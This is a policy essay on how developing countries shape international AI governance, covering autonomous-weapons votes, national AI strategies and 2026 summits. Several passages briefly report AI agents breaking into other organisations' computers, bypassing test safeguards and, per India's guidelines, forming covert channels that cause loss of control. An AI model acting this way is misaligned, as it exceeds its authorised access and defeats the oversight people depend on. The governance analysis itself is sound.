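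A country that hosts a data centre can inspect it. Abungu and colleagues want host governments to require reports on large training runs, fine companies that fail to file them and carry out random inspections. They also want governments to require anyone who rents out a supercomputer to check who the customers are. A host can enforce these measures by cutting the power to a site whose owner refuses to comply.

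However, few developing countries host such sites, and those that want them are competing with each other. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres of all kinds in Africa, less than 6% of the number in the United States. Abungu and colleagues expect poorer countries to get more data centres, partly because governments there are desperate for investment and will offer land and tax breaks. That desperation also makes it hard for them to impose conditions. Suppose Kenya and Tanzania both want a $1 billion data centre, and both plan to inspect training runs. If Tanzania drops its inspections, the company may choose Tanzania. Kenya can foresee this, so it may drop its own inspections first. If both do, the company can build in whichever country has cheaper power and face no inspections.

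The two governments could avoid this by agreeing on the same rules, preferably with their neighbours. In *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, Podar, Baffour and colleagues from Encode, a network of youth groups, point to a precedent. In the 1980s and 1990s, firms in rich countries shipped toxic waste to poor countries with weak environmental laws, until governments agreed to control the trade under the Basel Convention. African states went further in 1991 and agreed to ban imports of hazardous waste. But a coalition to keep out toxic waste is much easier to hold together than one that might turn away a billion-dollar investment, because a government that breaks ranks to get the investment can show its voters what is being built.

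### Votes and legitimacy

Developing countries hold most of the votes in the United Nations General Assembly, and voting there takes almost no resources. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind anyone, but they can put a subject on the agenda, set up talks and make it embarrassing to oppose a rule.

Legitimacy can be a similar source of influence. Podar and colleagues argue that if rules are written without the Global South, countries will dismiss them as Western-centric or neo-colonial and be less likely to comply. They cite the 2018 United Nations migration pact, which several governments abandoned. But those governments included the United States, Australia and Austria, so the pact is better evidence of what happens when rich countries reject an agreement. A developing country can bargain with its approval only when the powerful states want an agreement and care who signs it.

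Developing countries' influence can also make AI less safe. Abungu and colleagues worry that these countries will come to see highly capable AI as essential to their growth. They might then support weaker international rules, relax their privacy and labour laws, and invite companies to train frontier models on easy terms. Abungu and colleagues suggest training conferences to teach officials about the risks. Cai and Guan, by contrast, say one way for these countries to gain room to act is to shift the discussion from controlling risk to promoting development. A government that did this might win a better deal for its hospitals but weaken the safety rules that Abungu and colleagues want it to support.

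### Autonomous weapons as a test

Developing countries have campaigned for years for rules on autonomous weapons, so the campaign is a good test of what they can achieve through votes and legitimacy. Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a binding treaty at a meeting in Costa Rica in February 2023. The Caribbean Community made its own declaration that September, and West African governments followed in Freetown in April 2024. Few of these countries make advanced weapons, so they would give up little under a ban, and some have reason to fear cheap drones.

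Austria introduced *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the first UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, with the support of dozens of other countries. The Assembly adopted resolutions with the same title in 2024 and 2025. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes some weeks before the full Assembly. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

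| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | Vote still to come |

Support for the resolutions has barely changed, but their requests have become much stronger. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, according to the United Nations. In 2025 it called for the existing weapons talks to complete the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The 2026 text called for the negotiations themselves, according to the Red Cross statement in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

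Developing countries did not all vote the same way. India and Mali joined Russia and Belarus in opposing the 2023 resolution in the full Assembly (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty*, 2024). India and China abstained the following year (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*, 2024). India's votes complicate the "bystanders" argument, which uses India as its main example of an influential country. India also invests heavily in military AI, and the abilities that would give a country influence over a technology can also give it a reason to resist limits on it.

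The large majorities did not persuade the United States either. It voted for the 2023 resolution in committee, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). Two years later, the United States and Russia both opposed two other resolutions on military AI, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The United Nations reported that the full Assembly passed one of them by 167 votes to 5, with Burundi, Israel and North Korea also voting against it.

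### What the Geneva conference decided

States have been trying to agree on binding rules for lethal autonomous weapons through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In September 2026 they agreed on a text, although campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. The text set out elements of a possible agreement but left open whether that agreement would be binding, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

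At a review conference in Geneva that November, the member states had to decide what to do with the text. Brazil, Mexico and Panama joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand in proposing that negotiations begin, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. Russia held up the meeting on the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

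Delegates reached a compromise early on 21 November. A group of government experts now has two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered negotiations on a binding treaty. The majority got a timetable of two years instead of five, but the substance favoured the United States and Russia, which have accepted no limits on their weapons and can block a binding treaty again in 2028.

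It is hard to say how much of this result was due to developing countries. They supplied most of the votes in New York, and Brazil and Mexico helped lead in Geneva. But Austria introduced the resolutions, and the Red Cross, the Secretary-General and the Pope all pressed for a treaty. Without developing countries there would probably have been no large majority, though the great powers might have conceded about as much to a smaller majority.

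In the UN's trade and development body, the consensus rule mattered more than the size of the majority. Abungu and colleagues count winning that rule as a success for developing countries because it gave each of them an equal say. But consensus protects any country, weak or powerful, from rules it does not want, so developing countries that want to restrain powerful ones need a different procedure.

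They could leave the convention and write a treaty with whoever is willing, as governments did with landmines in 1997. The United States never joined the landmine treaty but largely stopped using such mines for many years, which suggests a treaty can affect states that stay outside it. But the effect may not last when a country feels threatened. In 2025, five of Russia's neighbours moved to leave the landmine treaty.

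### Nuclear weapons, climate and medicines

Developing countries took this route with nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons dates from 2017 and took effect in 2021, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan's Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so the treaty has not removed any warheads. Older channels have not done much better lately. In October 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 150 to 7 to back the abolition of nuclear weapons, as it had every year for the previous 32 years, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Five months earlier, a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had ended without agreement.

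Autonomous weapons are harder to confine to a few countries than nuclear weapons, which might help developing countries get a treaty on them. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told KPBS that individuals, criminals and armed groups could buy or even build some autonomous weapons. Because the United States cannot expect to keep cheap autonomous drones from everyone else, it may come to want a treaty for its own protection. Frontier AI falls somewhere between nuclear and autonomous weapons, because only a few companies can train the best models but others can copy an open-weight one.

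Small island states had more success with climate change. When they began pressing for a 1.5 °C limit on warming, larger countries were discussing 2 °C. They argued that some islands would not survive 2 °C. They also formed an alliance with rich countries that wanted an ambitious agreement, and the 2015 Paris Agreement commits governments to "pursuing efforts" to limit warming to 1.5 °C. Scientists then studied what that limit would require, and many governments and companies based their targets on it. In 2025 the International Court of Justice gave the limit further legal weight in an advisory opinion that Vanuatu had campaigned for.

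These islands produce almost none of the world's emissions, so this is about as much influence over a global norm as they could have hoped for. Yet large emitters did not cut their emissions nearly fast enough, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5 °C warmer than the pre-industrial average. The islands may have made warming less severe, but nobody can say by how much.

Abungu and colleagues use India's part in the Paris climate talks to show how forcefully a large developing country can negotiate. India insisted that rich countries should carry more of the burden, and the agreement says that developed countries should lead with absolute emissions cuts, while developing countries are only encouraged to move towards them. India mainly won more freedom for itself, so the case is weaker evidence that it could make other countries do something they don't want to do.

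Their most encouraging case is about medicines. A 1994 trade agreement required countries to protect patents for at least 20 years, which kept HIV drugs expensive while the disease spread through South Africa and Brazil. African states and their allies argued that public health should come before patents. In 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization confirmed that a government could license other companies to make a patented drug without the owner's consent. In 2003 they let countries without drug factories import these copies, subject to some paperwork.

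Manufacturers in India and elsewhere could already make the drugs, and the new rules gave them permission without requiring the drug companies to agree to change anything. Nuclear disarmament and emissions cuts, by contrast, depend on the countries that have the warheads and the power stations. Making frontier AI safer is more like disarmament, because an American or Chinese company has to act differently. Keeping open-weight models legal, or letting a ministry adapt them for its clinics, is more like the case of medicines, because developing countries already have engineers who can do that work and mainly need others not to forbid it.

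### The case for expecting little

The United States has the most to lose from global AI rules and has said it doesn't want them. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. It took a similar position in Geneva the following year, refusing to accept binding limits on weapons after more than a decade of talks. It therefore seems unlikely to accept limits on its most valuable companies at the request of countries such as Kenya and Chad.

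American opposition limits what a poor country can reasonably expect, because a treaty without the United States would not cover most of the companies it was meant to control, at least where they train their models. Some efforts may still be worthwhile, because governments change and other states can apply rules to American companies that operate in their markets.

Developing countries would also need to agree on what they want. Cai and Guan judge that the Global South is unlikely to become an organised "third pole" beside the United States and China in the near term, because its members differ too much in what they can do, whom they depend on and which rules they prefer. But they say these countries have "limited but meaningful agency". India and Brazil, which they group with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, mostly want control over their own technology and rules. Most African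 Union members put development first, while Southeast Asian countries try to balance outside rules against each other.

A university institute in Shanghai is not a neutral judge of whether developing countries could form a rival bloc, because China offers those countries its own plan for AI governance and its open models. The weapons votes still support the institute's judgement because they divided developing countries, with India and Mali opposing what Brazil and Mexico were campaigning for.

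Cai and Guan instead expect looser coalitions on particular problems, such as affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. Here a developing country often needs only a lower price, a permission or some help from its neighbours, and companies may be glad to cooperate in return for new customers. Such a coalition could get a clinic in northern Nigeria a chatbot that understands Hausa, but it would do very little to stop a company in California from building a superintelligence.

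## What national and regional AI policies put first

In their AI policies, many developing countries already aim for cheaper computing power and AI that works in local languages. These policies also show how much attention governments give to superintelligence, loss of control and autonomous systems.

A policy can omit superintelligence because its drafters never discussed it, covered the danger under another name, or decided that other work should come first. The reason matters to anyone who wants to change the policy. A briefing may be enough for an official who has never thought about loss of control, but one who has considered it and ranked it below deepfakes will need a better argument than those she has already heard.

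### India

India's electronics and IT ministry (MeitY) published its main AI policy, the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, in November 2025. In the introduction, the drafting committee notes that some experts expect AI to outperform people in communication, scientific research and creative work within a decade, and asks what this would mean for governance. Others would call such a system AGI, or something close to it, but neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence" appears in the main text or the glossary.

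The committee deals with loss of control much more directly, listing it as one of six categories of risk. The others are malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risks such as market concentration, and threats to national security, which include lethal autonomous weapons. It warns that AI systems might create covert communication channels and work together in ways that cause "disruptive loss of control". The agents behind the Hugging Face break-in eight months later coordinated in roughly this way.

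The committee mainly proposes human oversight to guard against loss of control, so that someone can review or override an AI system at critical points. It suggests automatic circuit breakers where software acts too fast for human oversight, as in high-speed trading. It also recommends regular testing and audit trails, especially in critical sectors. These measures would help an Indian bank that runs its own agents, but they would do much less about an agent that escapes from a laboratory in California, because no Indian operator could stop it.

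The committee says India should "require" human oversight in sensitive sectors, but decided that the country does not need a separate AI law for now. It prefers existing laws and voluntary measures, some of which could become mandatory later. In practice, the requirement depends on each sector's regulator. The central bank, for example, acted on it in its draft guidance of June 2026, which includes a kill switch.

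One of India's seven guiding principles is "Innovation over Restraint". The committee tells regulators to prioritise "real and present harm" and threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless necessary. It wants officials to prepare an incident database in the short term and run it in the medium term, but leaves scenario planning for future risks to the long term. India has therefore considered loss of control and decided how much priority to give it, but it has not stated a decision on superintelligence.

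The spending follows the same order. By February 2026 the government's IndiaAI Mission was offering over 38,000 graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, at subsidised rates and was aiming for 100,000, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). Related programmes were supporting 500 doctoral students and 13,000 other students. The cabinet had approved the mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 10,372 crore rupees, then about $1.25 billion. Computing received 44% of this and "Safe and Trusted AI" 0.2%, or roughly $2.5 million.

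That comparison somewhat exaggerates the neglect of safety, because chips cost far more than researchers, and researchers can use subsidised chips for safety tests. But $2.5 million over five years would not pay for many specialists. Lokmat Times' *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* reports that a minister told parliament the government was also funding research on deepfake detection, privacy protection and cybersecurity. Of these, only cybersecurity would help much against an escaped agent.

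### The African Union

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) recommends that the African Union Commission, the Union's executive, lead the continent's participation in debates about "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The recommendation does not explain what these risks are or what position Africa should take on them.

The strategy's section on safety mostly concerns security. By its standard, a system is safe if intruders cannot get in, data does not leak, and staff quickly find and fix any breach. A system could meet this standard and still pursue a goal its developers never intended. The strategy's list of digital, political and physical threats from generative AI comes from a paper the British government published before the Bletchley summit.

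But concern in Africa about keeping AI under human control predates that summit. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states to maintain that control and to make it a human rights principle.

The strategy also covers autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI. It warns that a system that wrongly predicts a conflict could help start one, because each side would respond to the other's preparations with more of its own. It acknowledges that African countries have taken little part in international talks on the subject. It proposes an expert group on AI, peace and security and an annual conference on AI safety.

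A more ambitious proposal is an independent ethics board to review plans for new, large-scale AI systems that could significantly affect African societies. The strategy gives the board no legal means of making a foreign company submit its plans, so in practice it would probably review African research groups. If it could review OpenAI's training runs, it would be one of the most powerful AI regulators in the world.

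The African Union's AI strategy is mostly about development. Its leading sectors are farming, health and education, and it calls on governments to share examples of AI tools that work in each. The African Union wants most of the money to come from African governments and companies, so that the continent controls its own AI. But it sets no overall budget and also plans to seek development aid, private investment and philanthropic funds.

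In May 2026, the OECD's entry on the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) still described the 2024 text, which is to be implemented from 2025 to 2030. The first two years are for setting up institutions and raising money. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects begin in 2028, the year in which the earliest forecasts place AGI.

### Five national approaches

Kenya's strategy for 2025 to 2030 is built around digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Nigeria's draft strategy of August 2024 covers infrastructure, the growth of an AI industry, adoption across the economy, ethics and governance. According to the African Union's summary, Rwanda's 2023 policy aims to build skills, open up data, improve public services and make the country "Africa's AI lab".

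None of the three policies makes advanced AI a main priority, but this is weak evidence that their governments considered and rejected it. Rwanda's cabinet approved its policy in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, when few governments had a position on the risk of losing control of AI.

Brazil and Vietnam have gone further towards binding rules. The bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 sorts AI systems by risk and bans autonomous weapons, but it exempts systems used only for national defence. The ban would therefore probably not apply to the armed forces, the most likely users. Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, requires that people keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene in their decisions. This requirement addresses some of the concerns raised in the debate on loss of control, and it applies to a hospital's scheduling tool as well as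 to a powerful agent.

| Document | Advanced AI questions | Action that follows | Where money or effort goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| India: MeitY guidelines, November 2025 | Names loss of control, agents and autonomous weapons, but not AGI or superintelligence | Human oversight, circuit breakers, incident database | Mostly chips, start-ups and research centres |
| African Union strategy, July 2024 | Names existential risk and autonomous weapons | Joint diplomacy, expert group, annual safety conference | Farming, health and education; no overall budget |
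| Kenya: strategy, March 2025 | Not a main pillar | General work on ethics and governance | Infrastructure, data and research |
| Nigeria: draft strategy, August 2024 | Not a main pillar | General work on ethics and governance | Infrastructure, industry and adoption |
| Rwanda: policy, 2023 | Not a main priority | Responsible adoption | Skills, data and public services |
| Brazil: Senate bill, December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | A ban with a defence exemption | Separate national plan, mostly for business and infrastructure |
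| Vietnam: AI law, December 2025 | Human control of AI systems | A binding duty to allow intervention | National AI development fund |

Brazil's spending resembles India's. Its national AI plan, announced in 2024, set out 23 billion reais for 2024 to 2028, of which about 103 million, or less than half a percent, was for regulation and governance. Writing rules costs little, so a small share doesn't necessarily mean a government takes regulation lightly. Enforcing rules costs more, and a regulator needs engineers who could earn far more at the companies it oversees.

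### Safety institutes in India and Kenya

India announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025, with a central office that coordinates work at universities and other partners. MeitY's committee wants the institute to test AI systems, draft standards, train officials and advise the rest of government. The institute is also meant to forecast AI's effects on jobs, privacy, online safety and competition. The technical projects the committee mentions deal with bias, privacy, explaining a model's decisions, and "machine unlearning" (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model).

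Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, tests whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. India's institute could do some of this testing, since the country has the engineers, but its published tasks do not specifically include it. Developers would also have to give the institute access to their models before release. The committee still had to ask for "adequate resources" for the institute in late 2025, so the institute was presumably not ready to take on much more.

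Kenya was the only developing country among the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in November 2024. In 2025 the network tested whether models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Kiswahili. Kenya also took part in a joint exercise on AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

This is a sensible way for a small country to contribute. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Kiswahili, and testers in London could easily miss this. Kenya needs people who know the language and understand the tests, and employing them costs far less than running a frontier laboratory. In return, its officials see how other countries evaluate agents and can use the same methods on products that Kenyan banks and ministries want to buy. Membership in the network doesn't give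 Kenya or any other country the power to delay a release.

### Kigali, April 2025

Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali on 3 and 4 April 2025. Its theme was the economic opportunities AI might bring the continent's young workforce. The summit produced an Africa Declaration on AI, which proposed a $60 billion fund for infrastructure, companies, skills and research. Rwanda and the Gates Foundation also agreed to set up a hub to help AI tools in health, farming and education reach more people.

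Much of the discussion was about use cases, or specific jobs that AI can do, such as spotting crop disease from a photograph. A health minister can estimate the cost of a use case, try it in 20 clinics and show voters the result, and a donor can then decide whether to fund it in 200 more. The African Union had already recommended starting with small experimental projects in public services to demonstrate AI's benefits. It also admitted that evidence of AI's economic and social effects in Africa was lacking, and successful pilots would help supply it.

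Reviewing AI by use case is a poor way to find some risks of advanced AI. A regulator can check whether a crop tool gives bad advice because the tool has a known purpose. An agent that can write software, send messages and make payments has no single purpose to check it against, and it may cause harm by doing a task nobody assigned. If a government organises all its AI work by sector, the farming and health ministries may each test their own tools while nobody examines the general-purpose agent they both use.

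### New Delhi, February 2026

The India AI Impact Summit, held from 16 to 20 February 2026, was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in a developing country. The organisers reported over half a million visitors. Safety, the reason for the first summit, came under one of the agenda's seven themes, secure and trusted AI. The other six were access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, science, social empowerment, skills, and efficient and resilient systems.

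The summit's main outcome was the New Delhi Declaration, which 92 countries had signed by March. They included China, the United States and Britain, the last two of which had refused to sign the previous summit's declaration in Paris. The text sets out shared ambitions and respects national sovereignty, so signing it committed a government to very little. That probably explains the wide support better than any new agreement about AI does.

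The declaration also takes note of several voluntary initiatives, including a charter for spreading access to AI and a collection of successful applications for other countries to copy. The initiative closest to the earlier safety agenda is the Trusted AI Commons, which will gather tools, benchmarks and good practices. Developers could use these to find dangerous behaviour in a model, but would still decide for themselves how to respond.

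In the separate New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, companies made two promises: to improve understanding of how people use AI, and to strengthen tests of how well it works across languages and cultures. At Seoul in 2024, 16 companies had promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The New Delhi commitments did not cancel the Seoul ones, but they added nothing about when a company should stop developing a model or decide not to release it.

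The language tests could still help with safety if companies test for dangerous answers as well as useful ones. Participants are to report their progress through an existing voluntary system.

In a May 2026 policy brief for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish call the summit "a defining global inflection point" and argue that it made the needs of developing countries central to the AI agenda. The South Centre does not necessarily share their views. The United Nations held a consultation alongside the summit on the new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and many representatives of poorer countries could take part because they were already in Delhi. For the same reason, the brief recommends holding later sessions of the dialogue in the Global South instead of Geneva or New York, which are harder to travel to and get visas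 for.

Narayanan and Danish also acknowledge that the declaration's language is aspirational, and want concrete results beyond the symbolism of hosting. By that standard, their praise is premature. Attendance and signatures show that the summit was popular, but a better test of its success would be how many countries gained computing power, money or expertise from it.

Alanoca and Okolo are much more critical, and say that organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions. Their account is partly compatible with this one, because a summit can include many more governments and still leave out the people who challenge them. For example, a Kenyan minister may have been heard more in Delhi than at Bletchley, while a union of Kenyan data workers was not heard at all.

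Someone worried about loss of control would have a complaint that neither assessment makes. Most of the world's governments and the leading AI companies met at the summit five months before the Hugging Face break-in and agreed on no new limits for autonomous agents. Limits might not have prevented the incident. But when the countries that had been missing from Bletchley and Seoul finally attended, safety was no longer the main subject.

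### Why development comes first

The reasons officials give are mostly economic. MeitY's committee says India's main goal at this stage is to use AI for growth, inclusion and competitiveness, and that existing laws can deal with many of the risks. *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines to Promote Safe and Responsible AI* (News On AIR, 2025) reports that at the launch of India's AI guidelines, the government's chief scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, summed up the approach as "Do No Harm" and stressed room for experiments and flexible rules.

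The African Union expects very large gains from AI. Its AI strategy cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add $1.5 trillion to Africa's economy, and describes this as 6% of the continent's GDP. But the strategy also puts Africa's combined GDP at about $3.4 trillion, which would make the gain 44%. The International Monetary Fund's estimate for sub-Saharan Africa under current conditions is 0.4%, far lower than either figure. Governments may be right to put development first, but some are relying on poor estimates of how much AI will contribute to it.

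A shortage of specialists explains part of the pattern. The African Union lists obstacles to joining global AI debates: meetings in expensive cities, too little information about their dates, technical discussions that few officials can follow, and the emigration of African experts. Some of those experts attend the talks, but on behalf of institutions elsewhere. A government with few specialists may leave superintelligence out of its policy because nobody in the ministry works on it.

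India is a useful comparison because it has many more specialists and pays for its own AI programme. Its guidelines cover loss of control more fully than the African strategy does, which suggests that expertise affects what a government notices. Yet India still puts growth first and leaves scenario planning for later. More experts might therefore lead an African government to write a better section on loss of control without giving the issue higher priority. Two cases cannot establish this, but they are a reason not to assume that officials who knew more would change their priorities.

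Donors may also influence what goes into a policy. UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and culture, gave technical support for the African strategy, which repeatedly recommends UNESCO's guidelines and assessment tools. Canadian, Swedish and German agencies pay for much of the research and training the strategy describes. In 2024 Nigeria's digital minister, Bosun Tijani, announced $3.5 million in initial funding for AI work from partners that included Google, Microsoft, Meta and United Nations agencies.

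African governments prioritized farming and health long before AI, so none of this shows that donors made them care about either. Donors probably have more influence on the parts of a policy where a government has no strong view of its own. For example, a section on risk written with UNESCO's help is likely to be about ethics and rights, while one written with the British safety institute's help might be about dangerous capabilities.

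Competition for investment, such as data centres, also gives governments a reason to talk about opportunity and keep quiet about inspecting training runs. MeitY's committee wants investors to see India as a hub for AI, and the African Union recommends rules that attract investment. This motive is hard to measure because officials are unlikely to give it as their reason for leaving something out. It also applies to rich countries, several of which have shifted their emphasis towards opportunity since Bletchley.

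Another possibility is that some Africans who know the superintelligence debate well reject its terms. An article from the Global Center on AI Governance treats AGI and superintelligence as one of many imagined futures, and one that technology companies present as desirable for everyone. It compares this with development projects after the Second World War, when outsiders defined Africa as lacking something and offered their own technology as the remedy. The article argues that Africans have taken part in every technological revolution since, but mostly in the worst-paid and most harmful work. Today that includes mining minerals in Congo and labelling data in Kenya.

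The article also objects to the word "intelligence". In Zambia, for example, people count social responsibility as part of being intelligent, while AI developers mostly measure abstract reasoning. On the Zambian view, a machine that reasoned better than everyone but damaged the community around it would be unintelligent. The article calls on Africans to imagine other futures for AI, and draws on fiction such as *Pumzi*, a Kenyan short film about water scarcity. Its practical recommendations are fair working conditions, respect for different kinds of knowledge and protection of the environment.

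This is a good reason for an African government to choose its own goals for AI, but a weaker reason to ignore what others are building, because an agent that isn't intelligent in the Zambian sense could still steal money from Zambian bank accounts. The article accepts that beliefs about AGI direct large amounts of money, energy and water. A ministry could reject superintelligence as a goal and still track the companies pursuing it.

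The article also does not show why any government left superintelligence out, since its author was not writing policy. Canada's development research agency and the British foreign ministry pay for the series it belongs to, so foreign donors also fund some of the African criticism of imported ideas about AI.

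## What developing-country governments said and signed at the United Nations

Khalilur Rahman, the foreign minister of Bangladesh, chaired the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026. At its close, he said 128 delegations had raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) puts the total number of statements at 194, so about two-thirds mentioned AI.

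The 2022 baseline is low because that year's debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the increase cannot have come from rich countries alone. Only about 65 members of the United Nations are high-income, so even if all of them mentioned AI, developing countries would still make up close to half of the 128.

The count includes even passing mentions of AI, though, so a president who praised a crop-disease app would count as much as one who feared human extinction. Rahman said many speakers were concerned with governance, asking who makes the technology, who benefits from it, who bears the risks and who is accountable for any damage. A government could ask the same questions about an automated lender without thinking about superintelligence. Finding out how many delegations worried about loss of control would require reading and sorting the 194 statements. The count does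 show that AI has the attention of national leaders, since most of them gave it some time in speeches that are supposed to last only about 15 minutes.

John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, a country of about 400,000 people, told the Assembly that well-governed AI could widen access to knowledge and improve public services. Badly governed AI, he said, could deepen inequality, expose critical systems, put people out of work and leave developing countries dependent on technologies and rules "designed elsewhere". Only his warning about critical systems relates closely to that summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. None of his points depends on AI surpassing people, so they would hold even if President Trump was right to dismiss predictions that AI will kill everyone. Trump told the same Assembly that the people making those predictions are the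 ones who exaggerated global warming.

### The leaders' call of 21 September

The day before the debate opened, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a one-page statement with 22 signatories. The statement cites recent cases of AI systems bypassing test safeguards and getting into real-world systems, and makes three demands.

The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification,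 and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

None of this is binding. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the call does not set up an agency, define the thresholds or create a testing regime. It is also unclear who would make the testing mandatory. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and neither government signed. The Jakarta Post reports that Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign either.

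The 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Five of the 20 are developing countries: Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye. Kenya is lower-middle-income, while the other four have been upper-middle-income, with Kazakhstan and Türkiye near the top of that group. Together the five have fewer people than Indonesia. No signatory on the launch list is from a low-income country, Latin America or South Asia. The large developing countries missing from the list include India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Mexico, Egypt and Ethiopia.

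Their absence does not show that they opposed the call, just as the missing signatures of the 118 countries did not show opposition in 2024. Some governments may not have been invited, or may have had too little time to clear the text at home. The call stayed open to other leaders after the launch.

The leaders want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", a condition that may be the most important part of the call for a poor country. It addresses the fear that safety rules will protect companies already ahead and delay access for everyone else. The demand for expertise and evaluation in all regions goes further, because someone would have to train and pay the evaluators, though the leaders did not name a sum or a donor.

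They also left open what should happen when safety and access conflict. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new open-weight model is very good at exploiting software flaws. Publishing the model would give it to criminals, but if the developer shares it only with selected partners, as Anthropic did with its restricted cyber model, a bank in Nairobi might have to defend itself with something weaker. The call supports both testing and access, so Kenya's president could sign it without saying which outcome he would prefer.

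Some of the same governments later signed a second declaration, which no developing country signed. This was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed on 9 November at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. The signatories were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on risk. Five of the six countries had also signed the September declaration. The five developing countries that signed in September may not have been asked to sign the Paris Call.

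### Two days later, at the Security Council

France, which held the Security Council's presidency in September, convened ministers on the 23rd. According to the Center on International Cooperation, this was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Council had discussed AI in general since 2023, and the United Nations recorded that a speaker briefing the Council in September 2025 had already listed loss of human control among the dangers.

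The guests in 2026 included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), Amodei asked for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, better ways to verify compliance and international reporting of serious incidents. Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions.

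Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", or simply receive standards they had not adequately helped to shape. She also wanted to make sure that new technology did not reproduce the economic imbalances of previous decades. Her own country is an example of those imbalances, since it mines most of the world's cobalt and sends it abroad for refining.

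Wagner's quoted remarks don't dispute the executives' warnings or add to them. Her complaint would apply to safe AI too, since people in Kinshasa could still have no influence over the price of a perfectly reliable model or the rules that came with it.

The United States offered little of what Wagner wanted. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", and that international bodies should share best practices so that countries could build their own capacity, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. That is reasonable advice for governments with engineers to train and money to pay them, but others would need more than best practices and would still have no say over the models they buy. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency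 response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. His proposal is closer to what Wagner wanted, but it leaves open who would write the rules.

Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan and Somalia, four other developing countries, also sat on the 15-member Council that month. They got much less attention than the executives and the great powers. Hürriyet Daily News, for example, reported what the United States, China, Britain and France wanted, but not any developing country's view. Pakistan and Somalia had set out their positions at the Council's AI debate a year earlier, and Pakistan did so again in November 2026.

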